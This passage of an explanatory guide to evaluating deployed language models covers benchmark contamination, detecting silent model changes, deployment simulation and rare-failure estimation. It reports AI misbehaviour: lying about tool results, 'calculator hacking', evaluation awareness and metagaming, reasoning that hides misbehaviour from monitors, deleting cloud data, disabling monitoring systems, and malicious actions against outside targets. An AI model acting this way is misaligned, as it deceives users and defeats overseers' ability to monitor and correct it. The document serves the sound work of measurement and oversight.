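A renewed public benchmark meets at most the first of the two conditions, because its items, such as olympiad problems, are unlike the questions a delivery company's customers send. Even freshness is not guaranteed, since a new test can reuse old material, and Tan and colleagues warn that a recent publication date does not prove that a test is clean. They also note that inflated scores do not always change the order of a leaderboard, so an old benchmark may still help the company choose between models, even though it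 poorly predicts how often the chosen model will be right.

### Adding a test to the training data on purpose

Comparing scores on old and new tests leaves it unclear how much contamination there was. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount. They trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. At temperature zero, models that had seen up to ten copies scored about the same as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to their maximum.

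The models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

A model is also less likely to reproduce a memorised solution when the software draws tokens at random, especially if the solution is long. If the model gives each memorised token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution exactly, but only a 2% chance for a 400-token one. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of the largest model that had seen 316 copies by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

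Further training on new web text weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems lowered the test loss if the model had seen few copies of the test. If it had seen many, fine-tuning raised the loss because the model partly forgot what it had memorised. A worse test result after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign that the earlier result was inflated.

These doses were large, since a hundred copies contain about 140 million tokens, roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. The same number of copies would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training text. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may differ at larger scales.

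A company can check whether a model has memorised a public benchmark by rewording the questions and seeing whether accuracy falls. Models lose some accuracy on reworded questions even when they have never seen the originals, so the company should also reword some fresh questions in the same way. If accuracy falls by 12 points on the public questions and 3 points on the fresh ones, memorisation is a likely reason for the 9-point difference.

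### What a test can show if the model has seen it

A tester often cannot be sure that a model wasn't trained on the test items. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers a tester who has a random sample of requests with correct answers and can see the model's reply to each. The developer may have trained on the same sample, and the model can be of any kind. Talwar proves that the tester can estimate accuracy reliably if and only if most requests fall on a small number of distinct cases.

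The impossibility half of the proof compares two models. Suppose the test has 1,000 items and no set of 1,000 cases covers more than 40% of what customers ask. One model is right about everything, while the other has memorised the 1,000 items and is wrong about everything else. Both score 100% on the test, but the second is right on at most 40% of real requests. The tester has to give both the same estimate of accuracy on real requests, so the estimate for at least one of them will be wrong by 30 percentage points or more.

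Talwar calls the property that avoids this problem amenability. Let *D* be the distribution of requests and *a_1*, *a_2*, … a sequence of numbers. *D* is amenable with that sequence if, for every *t*, there is a set *U_t* of at most *t* distinct requests such that

Pr(x ∉ U_t) ≤ a_t

where *x* is a request drawn from *D*, and if *a_t* comes as close to zero as one likes for large enough *t*. In other words, *a_t* limits the share of requests that the *t* most common ones leave out.

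Talwar gives the example of a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many passengers will ask "How much is a monthly pass?", and that question probably appears often in the training data. Removing it from the test to avoid contamination would be a mistake, because future passengers will ask it too and a remembered answer will serve them just as well.

Every distribution of text requests is technically amenable, because text is made of discrete symbols and the possible requests can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The important factor is how quickly *a_t* falls. If *k* cases cover nearly all requests, the number of test items needed for an error of about *α* grows roughly as *k*/*α*², compared with 1/*α*² for fresh items. With 200 common cases, the test needs hundreds of times as many items.

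Talwar cites evidence that some real distributions are concentrated. In a collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words accounted for nearly three quarters of all words used, and 10,000 for nearly 93%. More than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fell into one of 66 tasks. But a task can include many different requests, and the theorem covers them only if the model handles them all alike. The tests with typos and reworded questions showed that models often don't. For the delivery chatbot, the tracking data and conversation history that come with each message make almost every request unique.

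The company can use a simplified version of Talwar's procedure to measure how concentrated its requests are. It finds the 200 most common requests in one sample of its logs, then checks what share of a second sample falls outside them. If that share is 30%, a test on the common requests gives no information about accuracy on that 30%, as with the uncovered rows in the coverage table.

If the tester can get enough fresh requests with right answers, the ordinary interval applies and amenability no longer matters. But right answers are often expensive, so Talwar also considers fresh requests without them. Sending these to the model is useful if the right answers follow a rule that connects different inputs. For example, if a program should multiply numbers by 7, its answer for 12 should equal its answer for 112 minus its answer for 100. A tester can make many such comparisons with random numbers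 without knowing any multiples of 7. A self-corrector uses these connections to build a corrected version of the program from the program's own answers. The tester then checks the corrected version against the old items, whose answers are known, and counts how often the original and corrected versions disagree on fresh inputs.

The old items are still needed, because a program that consistently multiplied by 8 would pass the comparisons. Talwar's examples are mathematical functions with a simple structure, and nobody has a self-corrector for customer service. A tester could perhaps use the idea for narrow parts of the job, such as adding up charges.

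The theorem shows what a tester can guarantee about any possible model. Real models rarely get every seen item right and fail on everything else, and scores on GSM1k dropped far less than the proof allows. But a company with only a stale test cannot tell how far its own model is from that worst case.

### Detecting a changed model

Even a perfect score on fresh data applies only to the model that produced it. A provider may retrain a model, compress it to save money or alter the software that runs it without changing the model's name, and providers have sometimes missed faults in their own systems. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can compare the model's files with a saved copy, but a company that uses a hosted service can see only the model's outputs.

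Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to detect changes very cheaply. The tester sends the prompt "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Because these vary slightly with the server's load, the tester repeats the request several times and averages the values for each token. After doing the same on a later date, the tester calculates

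S = (1/m) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where *ā_i* and *b̄_i* are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *m* is the number of different tokens seen. To find out whether *S* is larger than ordinary noise would produce, the tester pools all the records, splits them into two groups at random many times and recalculates *S* for each split. If only 1 split in 1,000 gives a value as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

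One token is usually enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and most other changes alter parameters throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities slightly even for an unrelated prompt. In tests on altered versions of five open models, with ten replies from each version, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the parameters about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

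The researchers scored each method from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of changed and unchanged models). Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 over all 290 altered models, while repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The margins of error overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

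Chauvin and Le Merrer's team then checked 189 hosted models every hour, for more than four months in all. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so at the usual 5% significance level, a model that never changed would produce more than 400 false alarms a year. The researchers therefore required *S* to be large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, where customers might expect the most stability. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

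The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the models that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a method called B3IT that needs only the replies themselves. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the scores of the two tokens differ by *d* and no other token is close, the usual sampling formula gives the leading one, at temperature *T*, a probability of

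p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At temperature 1, the probability of the favoured token moves from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of replies to detect. At temperature 0.001, it moves from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough to detect it. When one token is clearly the most likely, lowering the temperature instead makes small changes harder to detect, because the same token comes out every time with or without the change.

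At temperature zero, a model can reply differently to identical requests when two tokens are almost equally likely, because rounding differences decide which one it picks. A tester can use these near-ties to detect changes in the model. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one reply. Five such prompts are enough, each sampled 50 times as a reference. Later, the tester collects three new replies to each. If prompts that used to alternate between two tokens now always produce the same one, or produce a token that never appeared before, the model has probably changed. An unchanged model will give three identical replies to an evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time, but the chance that it does so on all five, if they are evenly tied, is about 1 in 1,000.

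B3IT scored 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. It scored 0.87 when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. The best other method that used only the models' replies scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 hosted models. In a separate trial, they checked 53 models every day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

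If providers adopt deterministic serving, tied prompts will stop producing alternating replies at temperature zero. Testing would then be easier, because any difference between two replies to an identical request would mean that the model or the system around it had changed.

Neither method can show whether a model was retrained or moved to a new type of GPU, or whether a change is harmless or damaging. Chauvin and colleagues intend log-probability tracking as a cheap way to decide when to run more thorough tests.

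### What to rerun and when

The company needs two sets of test items. One is a fixed set of saved requests, each with the full text that reached the model, including the tracking data. The other is a new random sample of recent requests. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a chatbot with steady traffic:

| When | What to run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour or day | One of the two change detectors | A change in the model or the serving system |
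| After a detected change, a new version or an edit to the company's instructions | The fixed set of 1,000 requests | Whether the change affected the answers |
| Every month | 400 new requests, with answers checked by staff | Current accuracy, to within about 3 points |
| Every three months | 1,000 new requests, sorted by kind as in the coverage table | Current accuracy, to within about 2 points, and changes in what customers ask |

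The fixed set separates a changed model from changed requests. Suppose that the chatbot was right on 90% of requests in March and 83% in June. In June, the company also reruns the 1,000 saved requests from March:

| Requests | March model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from March | 90% | 89% |
| 1,000 from June | Not tested | 83% |

On identical requests, the June model is only 1 point worse. The other 6 points come from differences between the March and June requests, and the coverage table can show which kinds of request have become more common.

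The two comparisons have different margins. As Miller recommends, a comparison on the same items should look at the change in each item. If *b* items went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the change in accuracy and its 95% interval are

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With *b* = 45 and *c* = 35, the change is −1 point, give or take 1.8, so there may have been no real change. Treating the two runs as separate samples would have given a margin of 2.7 points. March's and June's requests are separate samples, and the margin for comparing them is 3 points.

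The empty cell in the table can matter, so the company should run the March model on June's requests if the provider still offers it. If that model gets 88% of them right, the new requests are only slightly harder for it than the old ones. Most of the drop then comes from the new model's trouble with the new requests, which testing on the March requests could not reveal.

The grading can also change. If a judge model grades the replies, the company should save some from March and have the judge grade them again in June. Any change in the scores of these saved replies comes from the judge rather than the chatbot.

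A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. The provider may train its next model on customers' requests, which would include the test items. Engineers who keep adjusting the chatbot's instructions to raise its score will also fit the instructions to those particular items. The company should therefore keep the set private, choose terms that forbid training on its requests, and replace perhaps a quarter of the items every few months. At each replacement, it should run the old and new sets on the same model so that it does not mistake a jump in the score caused by the new items for a change in the chatbot.

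## Predicting how often misbehaviour will occur after release

The tests described so far mostly measure how often a model gets the right answer. Before the delivery company switches to a new model, it also needs to know how often that model will misbehave, for example by claiming to have checked the tracking system when it has not. Developers face the same problem on a larger scale, and their usual safety tests do little to solve it because many consist of prompts that earlier models handled badly. A model that fails 5% of these prompts might misbehave in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations or 1 in 100,000.

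### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more direct method at OpenAI, called deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
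2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real service.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any important finds to the list and freeze the grader for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

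r_c(X → Y) is the share of replies that show misbehaviour *c* when model X continues conversations that people had with model Y. The method uses this share to predict r_c(X), the share of X's replies that will show *c* after its release.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Any earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

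The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned or related behaviour, such as lying about tool results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

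The delivery company could replay its own saved messages in the same way if it had also saved the tracking data that went with them. In 20,000 replayed messages, a misbehaviour that occurs 60 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 12 times. A count of 12 is consistent with a true rate from 31 to 105 per 100,000, so even a perfect simulation of this size would give only a rough forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

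The easiest thing to predict is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test that uses real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the rates for these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

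Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which is a weakness but different from predicting a change in the wrong direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. This comparison is fairer for a developer, who does not know before release which changes will be large.

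The forecasts of actual rates also look good at first. Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

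But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds, chosen to include good and bad forecasts.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
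|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something.

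The main statistical test asked whether the simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates. If a grader flags *K* out of *N* real replies, a forecast *p* receives the penalty

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

which, apart from a constant, is the surprisal of the observed count. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). It therefore brought no overall gain. Its success on lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit.

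The simulation predicted the rate after release more accurately than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer could reasonably keep the old rate as the default forecast and use the simulation as a warning that a rate may be about to change.

The simulation predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected a mistake in that analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

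### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, an error far too large to be due to chance. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated model ran under different conditions from the real one, or because users' requests changed after release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation once GPT-5.4 was out, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

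r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first ratio on the right compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it measures the mismatch between the simulated and real environments. The second keeps the model and environment fixed and measures the effect of the changed requests.

For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software. OpenAI generated the simulated replies with a different system from the one that served real users, and it has since fixed this. Engineers can correct such a mismatch more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. (The two errors can also cancel,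 so a forecast can be right by accident.)

The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour also varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Changes in users' requests are only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also edited the model's standing instructions during these periods. Williams and colleagues had sampled the old model's conversations from a long period, and they now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

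OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, tries to cancel the environment error by comparing two simulations, in which GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol each continue GPT-5.5's conversations. If the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, their ratio is still correct. For example, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 in simulation and 56.0 in reality, and GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Multiplying 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But applying the same correction to all nine kinds of content covered by Challenging Prompts brings four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts closer to the outcome and moves four further away, so the environment evidently doesn't distort every model equally.

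OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It found two statistically significant changes, a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in harmful mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of kinds of content tested, so chance alone would produce about one apparent change in every ten tests. The simulation had become more realistic, with a median environment error of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.4 results remain the best evidence of how well the method works.

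### Searching for misbehaviour that is not on the list

Graders count only the kinds of misbehaviour they are set up to detect, so the third step matters most for surprises. In this step, an automated audit searches the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that such an audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over these releases. It was also relatively easy to find, since according to OpenAI it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour they tracked. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence that audits work.

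They also calculated how common a new behaviour must be for an audit to find it. They assumed that an audit will notice anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. If a behaviour should appear 20 times on average, the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. Even with ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The detectable rate is therefore about 20/*N* for a sample of *N* replies:

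| Sample | Lowest rate the audit can be relied on to find |
|---|---|
| 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations | About 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 |
| 200,000 simulated replies | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 replies replayed by the delivery company | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. How reassuring this is depends on whether ten examples are enough for the audit to detect a new kind, which one retrospective success can't establish. The company could test the audit by inventing a kind of misbehaviour, hiding ten examples of it among the replayed conversations and checking whether the audit detects it.

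### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they do not look like tests. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result, it will look safer than it is. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's work and had it classify each as real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test runs as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations and, by OpenAI's figures, 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

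The figures near 100% are less alarming than they seem. The tests included a maths contest and a set of programming tasks that nobody had tried to disguise, and the copy relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning is better evidence of a problem. The researchers ran two groups of tests, one for scheming and one for cheating on tasks. The share of runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote that its alignment was being evaluated was 1.2% in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, every measure was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real ones.

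A low rate of awareness of being tested does not always mean that a simulation is realistic. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models often mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed. The commenter thinks this is why awareness was slightly lower in simulations without simulated tools than in real use, presumably because fewer of these problems occurred.

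### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent's next action may depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. A developer could let the new model work on live systems, but it might then leak data or delete files, which is the kind of harm the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model, GPT-5.4, to imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. When the agent called a tool, GPT-5.4 wrote the response. To do so, GPT-5.4 could consult the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code from the time of that run, look up past responses to similar calls, and read from network services without changing them.

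A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulation's realism by comparing a real and a simulated version of the same task and picking the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. A judge that could not tell the versions apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. A better judge might still have noticed differences. More usefully, GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates when it repeated its own tasks in the simulation.

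Developers have since used such simulations to compare models before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in simulations GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement in the next model. In 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring systems, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. With counts this small, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

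Evaluation awareness makes the result harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic simulation. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's performance. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version of Astra's tasks for the real one 42.6% of the time.

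When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, serious misbehaviour still fell by 57%, so openly expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra writes shorter reasoning that reveals less about its misbehaviour, and that monitors that could see its reasoning and actions generally detected less than they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, although OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could detect many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

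### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions of misbehaviour rates based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

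Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to determine whether a new model is slightly worse than the last. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, even though they came from models that did not show this behaviour.

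Predictions are much less accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A company that wants to forecast an agent's behaviour therefore needs records of agents carrying out tasks.

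Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that concealed the model's uncertainty roughly tripled. A reader can often catch a false claim about a tool by checking the tool's output, but may need to see the reasoning to know that the model had doubts.

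Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in elaborate situations, whereas most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

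### What the forecasts leave out

A forecast can match the observed rate and still be wrong about how often the model misbehaves, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose the delivery company's grader misses half of all invented delivery dates. If the true rate is 80 per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release, the company will predict 40, observe 40 and conclude that its method works. To find the missed cases, staff would have to read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed, and for rare misbehaviour that sample would have to be very large. Graders that rely on a model's reasoning can also miss misbehaviour that the reasoning doesn't reveal. OpenAI's grader for fabricated facts looks for claims that the model's reasoning indicates are untrue, so a model that stopped writing down its doubts would score better without becoming more honest.

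The forecasts also apply only to the kind of traffic in the sample. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. If the delivery company's new chatbot can issue refunds and the old one couldn't, last month's logs won't include customers trying to persuade it to issue one.

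Misbehaviour can be far more common in an unfamiliar setting. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is almost 200 times the rate of serious flags in the simulated Codex tasks, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests counted different things and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. A sample of routine programming work would have revealed this behaviour only if it happened to include a similar situation.

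OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million conversations.

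## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in a test

Simulated traffic directly measures only the misbehaviour that occurs in it. Suppose the delivery company worries that its chatbot might tell one customer another customer's home address. It draws 1,000 requests at random, checks one reply to each and finds no leaks. Even a chatbot that leaks hundreds of addresses a month would quite often produce this result.

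### What zero failures can rule out

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result, so the tester looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

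By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That allows up to about 3,000 cases in a million requests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons for complications that none of their patients had yet suffered.

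The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, the company would need three million replies without a failure. Related trials loosen the bound, as they widen an ordinary margin of error. With ten replies to each of 100 requests, the bound could be as high as 3%.

Zero detected cases may also mean that the test missed real ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If the company's grader catches a share *s* of real leaks, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*), so a grader that misses half of the leaks doubles the bound to 0.6%.

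### Elicitation probability

The rule of three treats each reply as a pass or a fail and ignores how close the passes came to failing. A request's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour, carries more information.

Two chatbots can have the same overall failure rate but very different elicitation probabilities. Suppose one leaks an address 1 time in 10,000 whatever the request, while the other always leaks one in response to a certain kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 requests. A test that samples one reply to each of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding no leaks from either chatbot. If the company samples 100 replies to each request, it will see about ten leaks from the first chatbot but still have a 90% chance of seeing none from the second.

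Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour testers can miss if they check only one reply per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They took one answer to each request at temperature zero, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

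| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B includes every request that got at least one harmful answer, even if the other 9,999 answers were refusals, so it does not show that most of the model's answers were harmful. The figure is also very sensitive to mistakes by the grader, a small fine-tuned model. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, because its error rate on that model would be only about 1 in 50,000 even if every flag were a mistake. But the grader may make more mistakes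 with models that phrase their refusals differently.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet happened. They measured the elicitation probability of each of a few hundred requests, estimated how quickly the highest values rose as the sample grew, and assumed that this trend would continue.

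Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* requests. The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which spreads out the very small probabilities. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The method assumes that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where *a* is negative. In other words, the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for the probability gives a power law,

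−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a)

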